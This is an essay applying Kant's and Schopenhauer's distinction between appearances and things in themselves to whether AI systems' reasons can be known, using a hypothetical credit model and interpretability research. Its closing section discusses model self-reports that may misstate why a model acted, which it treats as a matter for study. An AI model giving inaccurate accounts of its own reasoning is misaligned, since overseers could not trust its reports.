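Kant noticed that mathematicians and physicists built on one another's results, while philosophers who argued about the soul or the beginning of the world never settled anything. He attributed the difference to method. Whoever first proved a theorem about isosceles triangles worked out what followed from the concept used to construct the figure, rather than reading its properties off a drawing. Galileo rolled balls of known weight down a slope to answer a question he had framed in advance. Both brought a concept or question of their own to the object before learning anything from it.

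Kant used this idea to explain how people can know facts about objects a priori, which means without checking them against experience. His examples include the claims that only one straight line joins two points and that every change has a cause.

1. People know some facts about objects a priori.
2. If knowledge had to conform to objects that are what they are independently of any knower, people could learn about objects only by encountering them, and would know nothing about them a priori.
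3. If the objects of experience have to conform to the human way of sensing and thinking, people can know a priori whatever that way of sensing and thinking contributes.
4. So this knowledge covers objects as people experience them (appearances), and does not extend to the same objects considered apart from human experience (things in themselves).

This also applies to facts that people learn by experience, because experience comes through the same senses and concepts. Kant compared his proposal to that of Copernicus, who made little progress while assuming that the stars revolved around the spectator, and so tried assuming that the spectator revolved instead.

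According to Kant, people contribute two things to experience. The first is the form in which they sense objects, which is space and time. He isolates this form by removing everything that concepts add to an experience, and then everything that belongs to sensation, such as color. He calls the direct presentation of an object an *intuition*, which here does not mean a hunch. The second contribution is a small set of very general concepts, the categories, such as cause and substance.

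Neither the senses nor concepts give knowledge without the other. In the chapter of the *Critique of Pure Reason* on phenomena and noumena, Kant tests this by removing time from the concept of a cause. This leaves only the idea of something from which one can infer that something else exists, which does not even distinguish causes from effects. Mathematical concepts also depend on the senses, since people give meaning to numbers with their fingers, the beads of an abacus or strokes on a page. Because the categories, such as cause, have a definite use only with objects that people could sense, they cannot give knowledge of anything beyond possible experience.

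Kant also argued from contradictions. Someone who explains an event by its conditions can always ask about the conditions of those conditions, and wants the whole series. Kant held that the idea of the whole series contradicts itself if the objects of experience are things in themselves, but not if they are appearances.

Kant's position has well-known problems. Early critics pointed out that space and time could be the form of human sensing and also belong to things in themselves. Kant also treated the geometry of his day as certain, but physicists since Einstein have used a different one to describe gravity. Still, the argument about AI depends on Kant's conclusion, so it is fairest to grant it and see what follows.

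### The noumenon as a boundary

A thing in itself is a thing considered apart from the conditions under which people can know it. Kant thought that people can't know anything about things in themselves but must be able to think of them, since otherwise there could be "appearance without anything that appears". A person can think of something as long as her concept of it doesn't contradict itself, but to know it she also needs an object that matches the concept, and people get objects only through the senses.

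Kant often uses the word *noumenon* here and distinguishes two meanings. In the negative sense, a noumenon is a thing insofar as people cannot perceive it through the senses. In the positive sense, it is an object that some other kind of mind could grasp directly, without senses. Kant accepts only the negative sense, because nobody knows whether such a mind is possible.

Kant calls the noumenon in the negative sense a boundary concept. It contains no contradiction and marks the limit of what people can know through the senses, but nobody can find out whether anything corresponds to it. Kant compares the place it leaves open to the empty space around the material world. Someone who uses the concept properly can say where human knowledge stops, but not what things in themselves are like.

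Kant did not always keep to this rule. In *The Amphiboly of Concepts of Reflection*, an appendix to the same part of the *Critique*, he calls the object in itself the cause of appearance, and in the same sentence denies that anyone can think of it as a quantity or a substance. Readers have objected since the 1780s that he was not entitled to call it a cause.

### Two worlds or two aspects

Those readers also disagree about how many objects Kant was talking about. On the two-world reading, the clock on the wall is one object, and the unknowable thing responsible for it is another. On the two-aspect reading, there is only the clock, which people can consider either as they experience it or apart from their experience of it.

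Both readings have some support in the text. A passage in the first edition divides objects into a world of the senses and a world of the understanding, and describes the two as different in kind. But Kant adds that this division would seem to overturn his argument up to then, and he dropped the passage from the second edition. In the new preface he wrote that the object "is to be taken in a twofold sense", and in the revised chapter he denied that anyone can divide the world into two in a positive sense. The two-aspect reading therefore fits the later text better, although the remark about a cause of appearances is easier to understand if there are two objects.

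Kant used the distinction mainly to make room for free will. A person's action, considered as an appearance, follows from earlier events by natural law. But Kant restricted that law to appearances, so the person's will, considered as it is in itself, could be free. He wanted to show that science couldn't rule out free will, because he thought morality depended on it, but he did not claim to know that anyone is free.

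### The argument applied to AI

Someone could use these ideas to argue that no human will ever know why an AI system does what it does:

1. Explanations show an AI system only under human forms of intuition and thought.
2. The system's real reasons belong to it as it is in itself.
3. Therefore explanations never reach the system's real reasons.

This argument is a reconstruction. The nearest published argument is in Seo (2024), *Unexplainability of Artificial Intelligence Judgments and Functional Implementation in Kant's Perspective*. Seo draws on Kant's list of the forms of judgment and his account of definition, and expressly sets aside what Kant wrote about space, time and the senses.

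The most obvious objection is that the argument covers stones and clocks too. If a clockmaker finds that a stopped clock's spring has run down, and the clock goes again when she winds it, it would be odd to tell her that she still doesn't know why it stopped because she knows the spring only as an appearance. A Kantian can accept that she doesn't know the clock in itself. But in that sense AI systems are no more mysterious than clocks, and people would very much like to understand AI systems as well as they understand clocks.

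Kant also did not think that knowledge of appearances was second-rate, or that appearances were illusions. In the *Amphiboly* he argues that people can have objective knowledge only of appearances. He adds that people get deep into the workings of nature by observing and analyzing appearances, and that "no one can say how far this knowledge may in time extend". As a forecast for interpretability research, this is more optimistic than most of what researchers in the field wrote in 2025.

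### Whether human forms get in the way

Kant would accept that we can explain an AI system only through the forms of human cognition, because he thinks this is true of every object. That leaves open whether it is a problem for understanding AI in particular. A network is electrical activity in a chip, which people can study as they study any other object in space and time, such as a clock. It is also a mathematical function, made up of additions, multiplications and a few other operations on numbers.

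The Kantian argument looks especially weak on the mathematical side. According to Kant, a geometer who wants certainty should ascribe to a figure only what follows from the concept she used to construct it. There is no hidden triangle behind the one she defined that her way of thinking might distort. The same seems true of the function that adds modulo 113. It gives 17 for 70 + 60 because of relations between numbers, and it is hard to say what a network's multiplication "in itself" could be beyond multiplication.

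Kant didn't require people to be able to picture what they understand. A critic might object that a list of several thousand activations is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, which no human can picture, and that Kant gave "space has three dimensions" as an example of what people know a priori. But Kant wrote that five dots in a row are an image of the number five, while nobody can take in a thousand dots at a glance. For a thousand, people have a procedure for producing the image. Researchers likewise use procedures to handle thousands of dimensions. A probe's multiply-and-add rule, for example, works the same way for three neurons as for three thousand.

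So explanations of AI systems do depend on human forms, but this gives no reason to think that they leave anything out.

### Whether the real reasons lie in the thing in itself

The claim that a system's real reasons belong to it as it is in itself appeals mostly because of the everyday contrast between how a system seems and how it really works. In Kant's terms, both sides of that contrast concern appearances. For example, SmartCredit, the network that scored Lucie's mortgage application, may appear to mark her down for late payments when it really acts on her address. Kant allows people to say that the senses present objects as they appear and the understanding presents them as they are, provided that "as they are" means as parts of one connected experience. In his example from astronomy, an observer describes the stars as they look from Earth and Newton explains their movements by gravity,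 but Newton is still explaining things that people can observe. Researchers who trace Lucie's score to her address likewise understand the system better while still studying appearances.

Kant's theory of causes makes the difficulty worse. An internal reason makes a system give one output rather than another, and "makes" is a causal word. For Kant, a cause is something in time from which an effect follows according to a rule. So something outside time could not have made SmartCredit produce 550 on the day Lucie applied, at least in any sense of "made" that he thought people could understand.

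The claim also breaks the rule about boundaries. Anyone who says that the network in itself contains reasons, and that these differ from the ones researchers find, is describing what lies beyond the limit of knowledge. Someone entitled only to the negative concept of a noumenon can't do that. A defender could cite the sentence in which Kant calls the object in itself a cause, but Kant says nothing there about what the cause is like. The argument works only if the cause has a particular content, such as a goal or a belief about late payments.

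Either reading of Kant leaves the defender with something to explain. If there are two worlds, her argument places SmartCredit's reasons in a different object from the one that computes the scores, and she has to explain why they are SmartCredit's reasons at all. If there is one network with two aspects, researchers are already studying the network that has the reasons, and she has to justify saying that those reasons belong only to the aspect nobody can know.

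Kant's *Amphiboly* suggests that the word "inner" cannot rescue the argument, even though people say they want to know what is going on inside a model. Kant calls the complaint that we have no insight into the inner nature of things "entirely illegitimate and unreasonable", because whoever makes it is asking to know things without using senses, and so to be something other than human. He argues that the inside of a material thing is inner only by comparison, since opening it up reveals more parts, which stand in more relations to one another. A network fits this description very well. The number 13,483, which puzzled Lucie, means nothing alone and gets its significance from its relations to the inputs and to the later layers. Schopenhauer thought that Kant had given up too soon and that people do have access to an inner nature in their own case.

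The best version of the argument draws on Kant's account of freedom. If an AI system were a free rational agent in his sense, its actions might have a ground in the system as it is in itself, and no explanation could reach that ground. But Kant treated people as free because they are subject to moral obligations, and the argument would need a comparable reason to treat a language model as free. Even with such a reason, every output, considered as an appearance, would still follow from earlier events by natural law, as human actions do. Researchers could predict the system, find its errors and trace its considerations as before.

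### What people make and what they plan

Kant wrote in the second preface to the *Critique* that reason truly understands only what it "produces after a plan of its own", which seems to bear on AI more directly. Read alone, the remark would count against understanding a trained network, because nobody plans the weights, and the weights are what need explaining. On this reading, making such a network would not by itself help people understand it better than they understand a stone.

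The passage, however, is about experiments. Besides Galileo, Kant mentions Torricelli, who made the air support a weight that he had calculated in advance to equal a certain column of water. Torricelli had planned the experiment, though he had not made the air. Kant compares such an investigator to a judge who compels witnesses to answer his questions, and contrasts him with a pupil who listens to whatever the teacher chooses to say.

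Kant's remark describes the work of Nanda and colleagues on modular addition rather well. They formed a hypothesis about sines and cosines and designed ablations to test it. The remark supports the experimental study of trained networks. It also suggests that complete access to the weights has helped so little because someone who only looks at billions of numbers is in the pupil's position.

### Seo on the forms of judgment

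Seo uses a different part of the *Critique*. Kant held that every judgment takes one of three forms under each of four headings. "Socrates is wise" is about one individual, affirms something, connects a single subject with a single predicate, and presents this as a fact. Seo argues that AI systems' outputs cannot fit this scheme. His main examples are a network that outputs 1 when an image contains a human face and 0 when it doesn't, and another that sorts images into cars, dogs and cats.

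| Heading | Kant's three forms | What the output leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | universal, particular, singular | whether it concerns all images of this type, some of them or only this one |
| Quality | affirmative, negative, infinite | whether 0 means "this does not have a human face" or "this has a nonhuman face" |
| Relation | categorical, hypothetical, disjunctive | whether the network recognized a dog, applied an if-then rule, or ruled out cars and cats |
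| Modality | problematic, assertoric, apodictic | whether there may be a dog, there is one, or there must be one |

(An "infinite" judgment affirms a negative predicate, as in "the apple is non-red".) Seo concludes that all the forms of judgment overlap in an output, and he calls this AI's uncertainty, by analogy with quantum mechanics. He also raises the larger worry that if machine judgments had characteristics that human judgments lack, tools for explaining AI could only ever approximate those judgments.

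The examples don't establish that larger worry. The competing interpretations in the table are all human forms of judgment, and the problem is that several of them fit rather than none.

Seo's example of ruling out cars and cats is the most interesting because it concerns a real difference in how a network might work. A network could label dogs correctly without any grasp of what a dog is. Researchers can answer this question by experiment. They could show the network a teapot. If it labels everything that isn't a car or a cat as a dog, it should label the teapot a dog. They could also look inside the network for patterns that track muzzles and tails, remove them, and see whether the label changes. Nobody who studies networks from the inside relies on the output alone, because it doesn't settle the matter.

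Nothing in the network's computation may correspond to the difference between "does not have a human face" and "has a nonhuman face". If so, there is no fact about which of the two the network represents, and researchers haven't missed anything. Similarly, the oil light on a dashboard is off when the oil pressure is fine, and no one calls the light unexplainable because it fails to distinguish "the pressure is not low" from "the pressure is non-low".

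Seo gives most weight to modality, and in particular to softmax, the standard formula that turns a network's scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score for answer i, and the sum runs over all possible answers. In Seo's example, a network gives an image a 37 percent probability of being a dog and a 63 percent probability of being a cat. Seo objects that the formula turns every output into a judgment about what is possible, whatever the network's original judgment was like. He adds that the formula captures only part of what possibility is, since "we can draw a circle" is a judgment about possibility that involves no number.

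He is right that softmax discards information. Its output depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 1.00 for dog and 1.53 for cat give 37 and 63 percent, and so do scores of 101.00 and 101.53, so the percentages can't show whether both scores were high or both were low. But softmax is the last step of the computation, so this limits people who see only the percentages, while anyone with access to the network can read the scores before that step.

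The rest of Seo's paper concerns language models, which do produce sentences with subjects and predicates. He draws on Kant's view that nobody can completely define an empirical concept. For example, one person may define gold by its color and weight, and another by its chemistry. Seo argues that without a complete definition, there is no final test of whether a machine has implemented a concept, and that a model that uses the word "I" fluently may lack other functions that go with having a self. This seems a sound warning against trusting fluent language. But chemists understand gold very well without a final definition, so the lack of one can't be what makes AI systems hard to understand.

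### The interpreter's concepts and aims

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a view similar to Kant's but more modest. They argue that explanations of neural networks are *theory-laden*, meaning that they depend on the interpreter's existing concepts and assumptions. They quote the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who wrote that what scientists observe is "nature exposed to our method of questioning".

Even sparse autoencoders, which seem to let researchers discover a network's features without deciding in advance what to look for, depend on assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses one has already assumed that only a few features are active at a time and that they combine by simple addition. Particular designs add further assumptions. One popular type keeps only the strongest patterns in each list of activations and sets the rest to zero, which makes sense only if a feature is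 rarely both weak and important. If SmartCredit's pattern for Lucie's address was weak but tipped her score from acceptable to unacceptable, this design could erase the information she wanted. There is no general way to separate data into its underlying factors without assuming something about its structure.

This is weaker than Kant's claim because his categories are fixed. Every human uses them, and nobody can try out a different set. An interpreter's concepts determine which questions she can ask, but she can discover that her assumptions are wrong and replace them. For example, when the frequencies that suit addition failed to explain multiplication, researchers replaced them. If an explanation only reflected the concepts people brought to it, either set of frequencies should have worked equally well.

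Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that explanations are also *value-laden*, because what counts as a good one depends on what it is for. The bank and a court, for instance, need different amounts of detail about SmartCredit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore think interpretability has more in common with climate science or public health than with theoretical physics. People have to choose not only how precise an explanation should be but also how to measure precision, a point they credit to the researcher Nora Belrose. Suppose an account of SmartCredit is nearly exact on average across a million applicants but badly wrong about everyone on Lucie's street. It is excellent if judged by average error but useless if judged by worst error, and nothing in the network determines which measure to use.

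This rules out the idea that full comprehension means having a single best explanation that would suit every reader and every purpose. It doesn't show that people can't comprehend AI systems, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't claim that it does. If full comprehension means grasping all the reasons that matter, somebody has to decide which reasons matter. Once a court has decided that it cares about anything that moved Lucie's score by more than ten points, whether her address did so is a question of fact. A separate difficulty would arise if several incompatible explanations fitted the facts equally well.

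### Explanation without an end

Kant opened the *Critique* by observing that human reason keeps raising questions it can't answer. Each explanation refers to some condition, people then ask about that condition, and since the questions never cease, the work "must always remain incomplete". He concluded that people should treat complete explanation as a goal that keeps them looking, without expecting to reach it. Applying this to AI is also a reconstruction, but it suggests that researchers could keep improving their explanations forever without finishing.

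Kant thought that the series of conditions in nature never ends for us because nobody ever has the whole of nature in front of them. Some questions about AI lead into a similar series. A language model answers "Austin" because a pattern for Dallas activated a pattern for Texas. That happened because of its weights, which came from training on text that people wrote for reasons of their own, and so on into the history of Texas. But a question about the model's internal reasons covers only what happens between the input and the output, which in SmartCredit is ten layers. Researchers have the whole network in a finite file. The explanation may be far too long for anyone to read, but that is a different obstacle from an endless series of conditions.

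The point is stronger for AI systems that do more than run a network once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a model, which only assigns probabilities to the next token, from the system built around it, which takes the actions. The system may run the model thousands of times, search the web, take notes and exchange messages with other systems. A pattern inside the model may be just a pointer to something stored elsewhere, and a group of systems may behave in ways that no single member's internals explain, as a flock of birds does. For a system that keeps reading and writing on the open internet, no single file contains everything that shapes its behavior. Researchers can still explain a particular action by recording what the system read and did beforehand, but they have to decide how far to trace the causes.

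### Hidden motives

Kant thought that people don't fully know even their own reasons. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that even the strictest self-examination never fully reveals our secret motives. A woman who makes a great sacrifice for a friend may examine herself and find no motive except duty. She still can't rule out that her real motive was a hidden impulse of self-love, because people like to credit themselves with nobler motives than they have.

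The *Critique* contains a more theoretical version of this doubt. People observe their own minds only through what Kant calls inner sense, so they know even themselves only as appearances. In the *Refutation of Idealism*, added in 1787, he also argues that inner experience is possible only through experience of outer things. Looking inward therefore gives people no privileged access to things in themselves.

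Kant's remark was about people, but it also lowers the standard of understanding that anyone could fairly demand for AI systems. If people rely on one another every day without fully knowing their own motives, then incomplete knowledge of an AI system's reasons doesn't by itself make the system alien or unusable.

It also points to a difficulty in checking an AI system, though one that has nothing to do with things in themselves. The woman can't rule out a motive she has not noticed. Researchers are better placed, since she can't remove her self-love and relive the day to see whether she makes the same sacrifice, but they can remove a suspected consideration from a network and rerun the same case as often as they like. That works for considerations they have thought of, but SmartCredit may also react to combinations of inputs that nobody has thought to try. Researchers can show fairly directly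 that Lucie's address lowered her score. To show that nothing else did, they would need an account of everything in the network that could have affected it.

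## Schopenhauer on outer explanation and inner nature

Even if researchers had such an account and could list everything in SmartCredit that affected Lucie's score, Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860) would have thought it incomplete. Schopenhauer, a German philosopher who adopted Kant's distinction between appearances and things in themselves, held that causal explanation shows which events follow which but leaves out the inner nature of whatever is acting. He thought people know such an inner nature directly only in their own willing. His philosophy doesn't support the conclusion that an AI system's real reasons are hidden from everyone outside it, because he held that reasons belong only to the outer side of things.

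### Four kinds of reason

Schopenhauer's dissertation, *On the Fourfold Root of the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (1813, revised 1847), begins with the general statement that "nothing is without a ground", meaning that everything has a reason, as Cartwright, Erdmann and Janaway (2022) explain in their *Introduction* to the work. Schopenhauer thought that this statement covered four different relations, which people often confuse.

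| Reason for | What it explains | Example | In SmartCredit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming | a change, by an earlier change | heat makes the mercury in a thermometer rise | voltages in one part of the chip change the voltages in the next |
| Knowing | why a judgment is true, by what supports it | the risen mercury shows that the room is warmer | a probe's high score shows that a layer carries information about late payment |
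| Being | a fact about space or number, by another such fact | two sides of a triangle are equal because two of its angles are | the score is 550 because the sums come to 550 |
| Acting | an action, by a motive | a man crosses the road because he has seen a friend | Lucie's late payments count against her, if a network can have motives |

The rising mercury in a thermometer is an effect of the heat and also a reason for believing in the heat, so the two are easy to confuse. Schopenhauer's complaint about Euclid is a more useful example. To prove that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides, Euclid supposes that the sides are unequal and derives the absurdity that a smaller triangle equals a larger one. Schopenhauer accepted the proof but said it left him feeling as if a conjuror had taken something out of his pocket. It gives a reason for knowing that the sides are equal but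 no insight into why they are. He preferred to point out that two lines drawn from the ends of a base at the same angle can only meet at a point equally far from both ends.

Someone who multiplies out all of SmartCredit's weights is in the position of Euclid's reader, because she has proved that the score is 550 but has no idea why. The dials that Nanda and colleagues found in their network for modular addition are closer to what Schopenhauer wanted, because a person who follows them can see why 17 has to rank highest. One common complaint about neural networks is that knowing all the numbers doesn't amount to understanding. Schopenhauer had already made this complaint about geometry, where he thought a better explanation would solve the problem.

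### Where causal explanation stops

Schopenhauer thought that even better explanations would leave some things unexplained. In *The World as Will and Representation* (1818, with a second volume in 1844), he argued that nobody can explain the principle of sufficient reason itself, because every explanation relies on it. He also thought explanations in natural science end in forces that scientists have to accept without explaining.

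A physicist can use the law of gravity to calculate when a dropped stone will land. In Schopenhauer's view, the law describes when and how strongly gravity acts, but not what gravity is or why bodies have weight. He called whatever an explanation leaves unexplained in this way a *qualitas occulta*, or hidden quality. Explanations of what people do have the same limit. Suppose a man sells his house because a buyer offers him twice what it is worth. The offer explains the sale only if he cares more about money than about staying. Schopenhauer called this disposition the man's character, and held that nobody can give a reason why he has that character and not another.

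Schopenhauer compared a philosopher who has learned all of science to a guest at a party of strangers. Each person introduces the next as a friend or a cousin, but the guest keeps wondering what he has to do with any of them, and more introductions wouldn't help. Similarly, a cause determines when and where something happens by relating it to something else, and a longer chain of causes gives more knowledge of the same kind.

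Physicists have got much further than Schopenhauer expected. They now explain elasticity and chemical affinity, both on his list of forces, by electrical interactions between atoms. As Hacyan (2018) notes in *Schopenhauer on Space, Time, Causality and Matter*, general relativity describes gravity as a field, which can be interpreted as a kind of geometry. Schopenhauer allowed for some of this, since he thought that deriving one force from another was real progress and that the number of basic forces would shrink. But he was a poor judge of where the shrinking would stop. He mocked the theory that colors differ in the frequency of a vibration, asking whether color-blind people were simply unable to count the beats, but physicists still distinguish colors of light by frequency. Still, he seems to be right that something is always left unexplained, because current physics takes some quantities,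 such as the charge of the electron, as measured facts.

### What people know from inside

A woman reaching for a glass of water can see her hand move, but she also knows the movement in another way, because she is the one who wants the water and reaches for it. If she knew her body only by looking at it, she would see her hand reach for the glass as regularly as stones fall, and would have to attribute the movement to some unknown force. Schopenhauer thought that her willing and the movement were a single event, which she knows both from inside and from outside, and so he denied that one causes the other. In section 43 of the *Fourfold Root*, he writes that "the action of motives (motivation) is causality seen from within."

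Schopenhauer held that willing and moving are one event, but a man who wakes up with a paralyzed arm can try to lift it and fail, which suggests that they are two. Schopenhauer would call the failed attempt a mere intention, since he counted something as an act of will only when the person carried it out. This reply seems to make his claim true by definition rather than something he discovered.

Schopenhauer relied heavily on this inside knowledge. In the chapter *On the Possibility of Cognizing the Thing in Itself* (trans. Norman, Welchman and Janaway, 2022), he describes his philosophy as taking the step from appearances to things in themselves that Kant had "dismissed as impossible". He argues that a person who looks at something has only a picture of it in her mind, and a picture of a thing can't be what that thing is for itself. But she is also one of the things in the world, so in her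 own case she doesn't have to get in from outside. Schopenhauer compares this to a secret tunnel into a fortress that no army could storm.

He then extended the idea to everything else. Each person knows her own body from inside and outside, but knows all other bodies only from outside. She can conclude that only hers has an inside, or that the others have one too. Schopenhauer thought that nobody could refute the first view, but that anyone who seriously held it needed a cure more than an argument. He chose the second and applied it to people, animals, plants and stones. A young bird builds a nest without any idea of the eggs it will lay, so he concluded that something can will an end without knowing what the end is. Spinoza had written that a stone flying through the air would, if it were conscious, believe that it was moving of its own will. Schopenhauer added that the stone would be right.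 He meant that a stone's weight is the same sort of thing as human willing, in a much weaker form, though he called it insane to think that stones have motives.

This is a lot to conclude from one case. Schopenhauer supports it mainly by arguing that people know of nothing besides will and appearances, so they have nothing else from which to imagine the inside of a stone. But a stone may well have a nature that people can't imagine. Kant would have said so, and the argument from analogy gives no reason to think otherwise.

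### A reconstruction for AI

Someone could use Schopenhauer's ideas to argue that no human will ever know an AI system's reasons:

1. Outer explanation never gives a thing's inner nature.
2. People can know an inner nature only from within.
3. An AI system's real reasons are part of its inner nature.
4. People are not inside the system, so they cannot know its real reasons.

This is a reconstruction, and Schopenhauer never wrote anything like it about machines. He did know of mechanical calculators. In *Schopenhauer's Inverted Turing Test*, Bather Woods quotes Schopenhauer's remark that arithmetic must be the lowest of all mental activities because a machine can do it. Bather Woods infers from this that whatever a machine can do is not a high form of intelligence. This principle concerns how to rank mental activities and leaves open whether a machine could have reasons that nobody else can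 know.

Schopenhauer would have rejected the third premise. A motive is something a person perceives or thinks of, so he counted it as an appearance, and he held that it moves her as necessarily as a push moves a ball. He called the will itself groundless because he thought the principle of sufficient reason applied only to appearances. On this view, a thing's inner nature contains no reasons to find. If SmartCredit marked Lucie down for her late payments and not for her address, that is a fact about what served as a motive, and outer explanation can account for it.

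A defender could make a better, though narrower, argument by appealing to character. Lucie's late payments lowered her score only because SmartCredit is the kind of system that treats late payments as bad, just as the offer led to a sale only because the man cared about money. Perhaps we can find out which consideration affects the system but can't know why it does.

### A clock, a plant, a person and a language model

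Suppose a pendulum clock runs ten minutes slow each day. The clockmaker finds that the pendulum is too long, shortens it, and the clock keeps time. According to Schopenhauer, she still can't explain the inner nature of gravity, which pulls the pendulum down. But gravity also pulls on the pendulums of clocks that keep good time, so its inner nature can't be the reason this one was slow.

The same is true of the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Schopenhauer observed that its movements look very much like actions done from motives, although the plant knows nothing. He classed the touch as a stimulus, meaning a cause whose effect is out of proportion to it, and believed the folding was an expression of will. He thought an oak was an expression of will too, but its leaves don't fold. Botanists explain the difference by how water moves out of certain cells at the base of the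 mimosa's leaves, and the shared inner nature adds nothing to this explanation.

Other people are a harder case for a defender of the argument. Suppose a woman sees her brother leave a party as soon as his former boss arrives. If people can know an inner nature only from within, and his reasons are part of his inner nature, then she can't know why he left, because she can't get inside him any more than she can get inside a computer. Schopenhauer avoided this kind of result through his analogy. Her brother has a body like hers, and she knows from her own case what it is to want to avoid someone, which helps her understand him. But she knows from the timing, which is outer evidence, that he left because of the boss and not because of the music.

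The second premise therefore has to allow for knowledge by analogy, which raises the question of how far the analogy extends. Schopenhauer thought that people are sure what animals want, since all animals want to live, be well and have offspring, but are unsure what animals think. With language models it is almost the reverse, because researchers can sometimes identify what a model represents, such as Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, but can hardly say whether it wants anything. Schopenhauer described teeth and throat as hunger made visible, and a model has neither. Its sentences resemble human ones because it learned from human text, and they would whether or not anything inside it resembled human willing.

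A defender might treat the chips as the model's body. Schopenhauer would certainly have said that they have an inner nature, as all matter does. But a model moved to different chips will still answer "Austin" by way of Texas. If its reasons belonged to the inner nature of a particular body, they should not survive the move so easily.

### Whether there is an inside, and what it would hide

All this assumes that a model has an inner side. If it doesn't, a complete account of its computation leaves nothing out. Schopenhauer's best reply is that nothing real can consist entirely in its effects on other things, because then it would be nothing in itself. Even if he is right, this shows only that a model has the same sort of inside as a pebble, and a pebble has no reasons to understand. A more cautious defender could say that outsiders can't prove that a model has no inner life. That is true,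 but it shows only that they might be missing something, not that they can never know the model's reasons.

Schopenhauer thought that willing is the action itself, as the person who acts knows it, rather than a feeling that comes along with it. This is a good answer to the idea that, if there is something it is like to be an AI model, outsiders might miss how a consideration feels to the model but still find out which consideration it was and what effect it had. When a man snatches his hand off a hot stove because it hurts, a scientist who had traced every nerve but never felt pain would seem to have missed the reason. If a model could be in pain, a description of its computation might likewise omit something very important about it.

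But Schopenhauer's view also limits how much can be hidden in this way. He held that every act of will is also a movement of the body. For a network, the nearest equivalent is that anything inside it that changes its output also shows up as a change in its activations. The scientist who has never felt pain can still discover that the man moved his hand because the stove was hot and not because the kettle whistled, and she can predict that he won't move it if the stove is cold. The gap in her knowledge doesn't keep her from finding out which consideration he acted on.

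Schopenhauer also denied that people can know their own thinking from within. He argued that people who look inward find only what they want, fear or hope for, because whatever does the knowing can't be one of the things it knows. They infer their faculties, such as understanding and reason, from what they can do with them. Most of what researchers hope to find in a network, including the step from Dallas to Texas, resembles thinking more than wanting. If Schopenhauer is right, nobody has observed steps like that from within, even in their own mind, so the lack of an inside view can't be what makes a network harder to understand than a person.

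### Where an explanation of a network ends

The explanation of why Lucie scored 550 ends in multiplication and addition, whereas the explanation of why a stone falls ends in a force that nobody can explain. If she asks why the weights are what they are, the bank can point to the old cases and the training procedure, so nothing here looks like a hidden quality. Schopenhauer regarded mathematics as the only subject in which people could know a fact and know why it holds in the same act, and he said that nobody goes on to ask why 2 + 2 = 4.

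Schopenhauer's first reply would have been that arithmetic is clear because it has no content. Hacyan quotes his remark that "Where calculating begins, understanding ends", and explains that Schopenhauer thought mathematics could measure the material world but never show how its causes work. Schopenhauer wrote that if scientists reduced all of nature to a problem in arithmetic, everything would have an explanation, but only the form of the world would be left, without its content.

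This point is fair for a stone, which is a physical object, because an equation for its fall describes only its motion. But what a network computes is arithmetic. The electrical forces in the chip are as mysterious as any other forces, but engineers design chips so that those forces carry out the right sums, and the sums determine the score.

The second reply to the defender is that we can investigate why a network has the character it does. Its weights resemble what Schopenhauer called character, because they stay the same while the inputs change, and we take them for granted whenever we explain an output. He thought that with people, explanation had to stop at character. But SmartCredit's engineers could remove the cases in which human assessors had punished late payment, retrain the network from the same starting weights, and see whether it still marked people down for paying late. If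 it no longer did, they would have explained part of its character. This is expensive for a large model, and most of what such a model has learned remains unexplained, but not because a hidden force prevents explanation.

The defender can then ask why the assessors disliked late payers. The answer may ultimately depend on something about human character that nobody can explain, but that would be a mystery about the assessors.

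### The limits of knowing from within

Schopenhauer thought that people know even themselves only in part. He argued that their inner knowledge is free of space and causality but still takes place in time, so a person knows her will only in successive acts and never as a whole. She learns her character from experience, by seeing what she does. He describes people who are certain they could begin a different life at any moment, then find to their astonishment that they go on behaving as before. He also accepted that the will might have properties that nobody could know even from within.

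So if full comprehension meant complete knowledge of an inner nature, nobody would fully comprehend anyone, including themselves, and the same limit would apply to AI systems.

One could reply that some inner knowledge is better than none. Schopenhauer wrote that in a person's own willing the thing in itself has thrown off most of its veil, and people have no such inner view of a machine. This difference is real, and it may be why many people feel they understand a friend in a way they don't understand a chatbot. It helps less with finding out particular reasons. The brother who left the party knows from within that he wanted to go, but if Kant was right about hidden motives, he can be wrong about why.

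If a model did have some view of itself from within, it would have information its makers lacked, and they could ask it for that information. But they would receive its answer from outside, as they would another person's, so they would still have to check it against the model's computation. Researchers have begun to run experiments of this kind.

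## Whether a model can report its own reasons

Suppose the bank replaces SmartCredit with a language model, and Lucie asks it why her score is 550. The model's output is that her late payments lowered the score. This is a self-report, meaning any statement a model generates about why it did something, whether in an answer or in its written reasoning. The explanation might be true, but a clerk who knew nothing about the model could have given Lucie the same one, because it is well known that lenders dislike late payers.

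Philosophers say that a person has *privileged access* to her own mental state if she can know about it in a way that nobody else can. A model would have privileged access if its report depended on its internal state through some route inside the model, so that the report could be right where an observer with only the inputs and outputs would have to guess. The clerk has no such route. If Lucie's address had lowered her score, he would still blame the late payments, and a model that had only learned how people talk about credit would give the same explanation. Since a report can be true without privileged access, researchers have to test for it by changing the internal state and seeing whether the report changes with it.

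People are often in the clerk's position when they explain themselves. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study that asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, all of them identical. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered. There is nothing unflattering about choosing the stockings on the right, so this mistake differs from the kind Kant described, in which people hide unflattering motives from themselves. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their own behavior by applying a common theory about what causes such behavior, which is why an outsider tends to give the same explanation. They accepted that people have private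 knowledge of what they are feeling, attending to or planning, so a shopper can know which pair she prefers without knowing how she came to prefer it.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A language model can make the same kind of mistake about its own arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a stand-in network out of features, used it to work out which features drove which others, and tested the result by intervening on the real model. They found two parallel routes. One estimates that the sum is in the low nineties. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The estimate can be slightly off because only one number in that range ends in 5.

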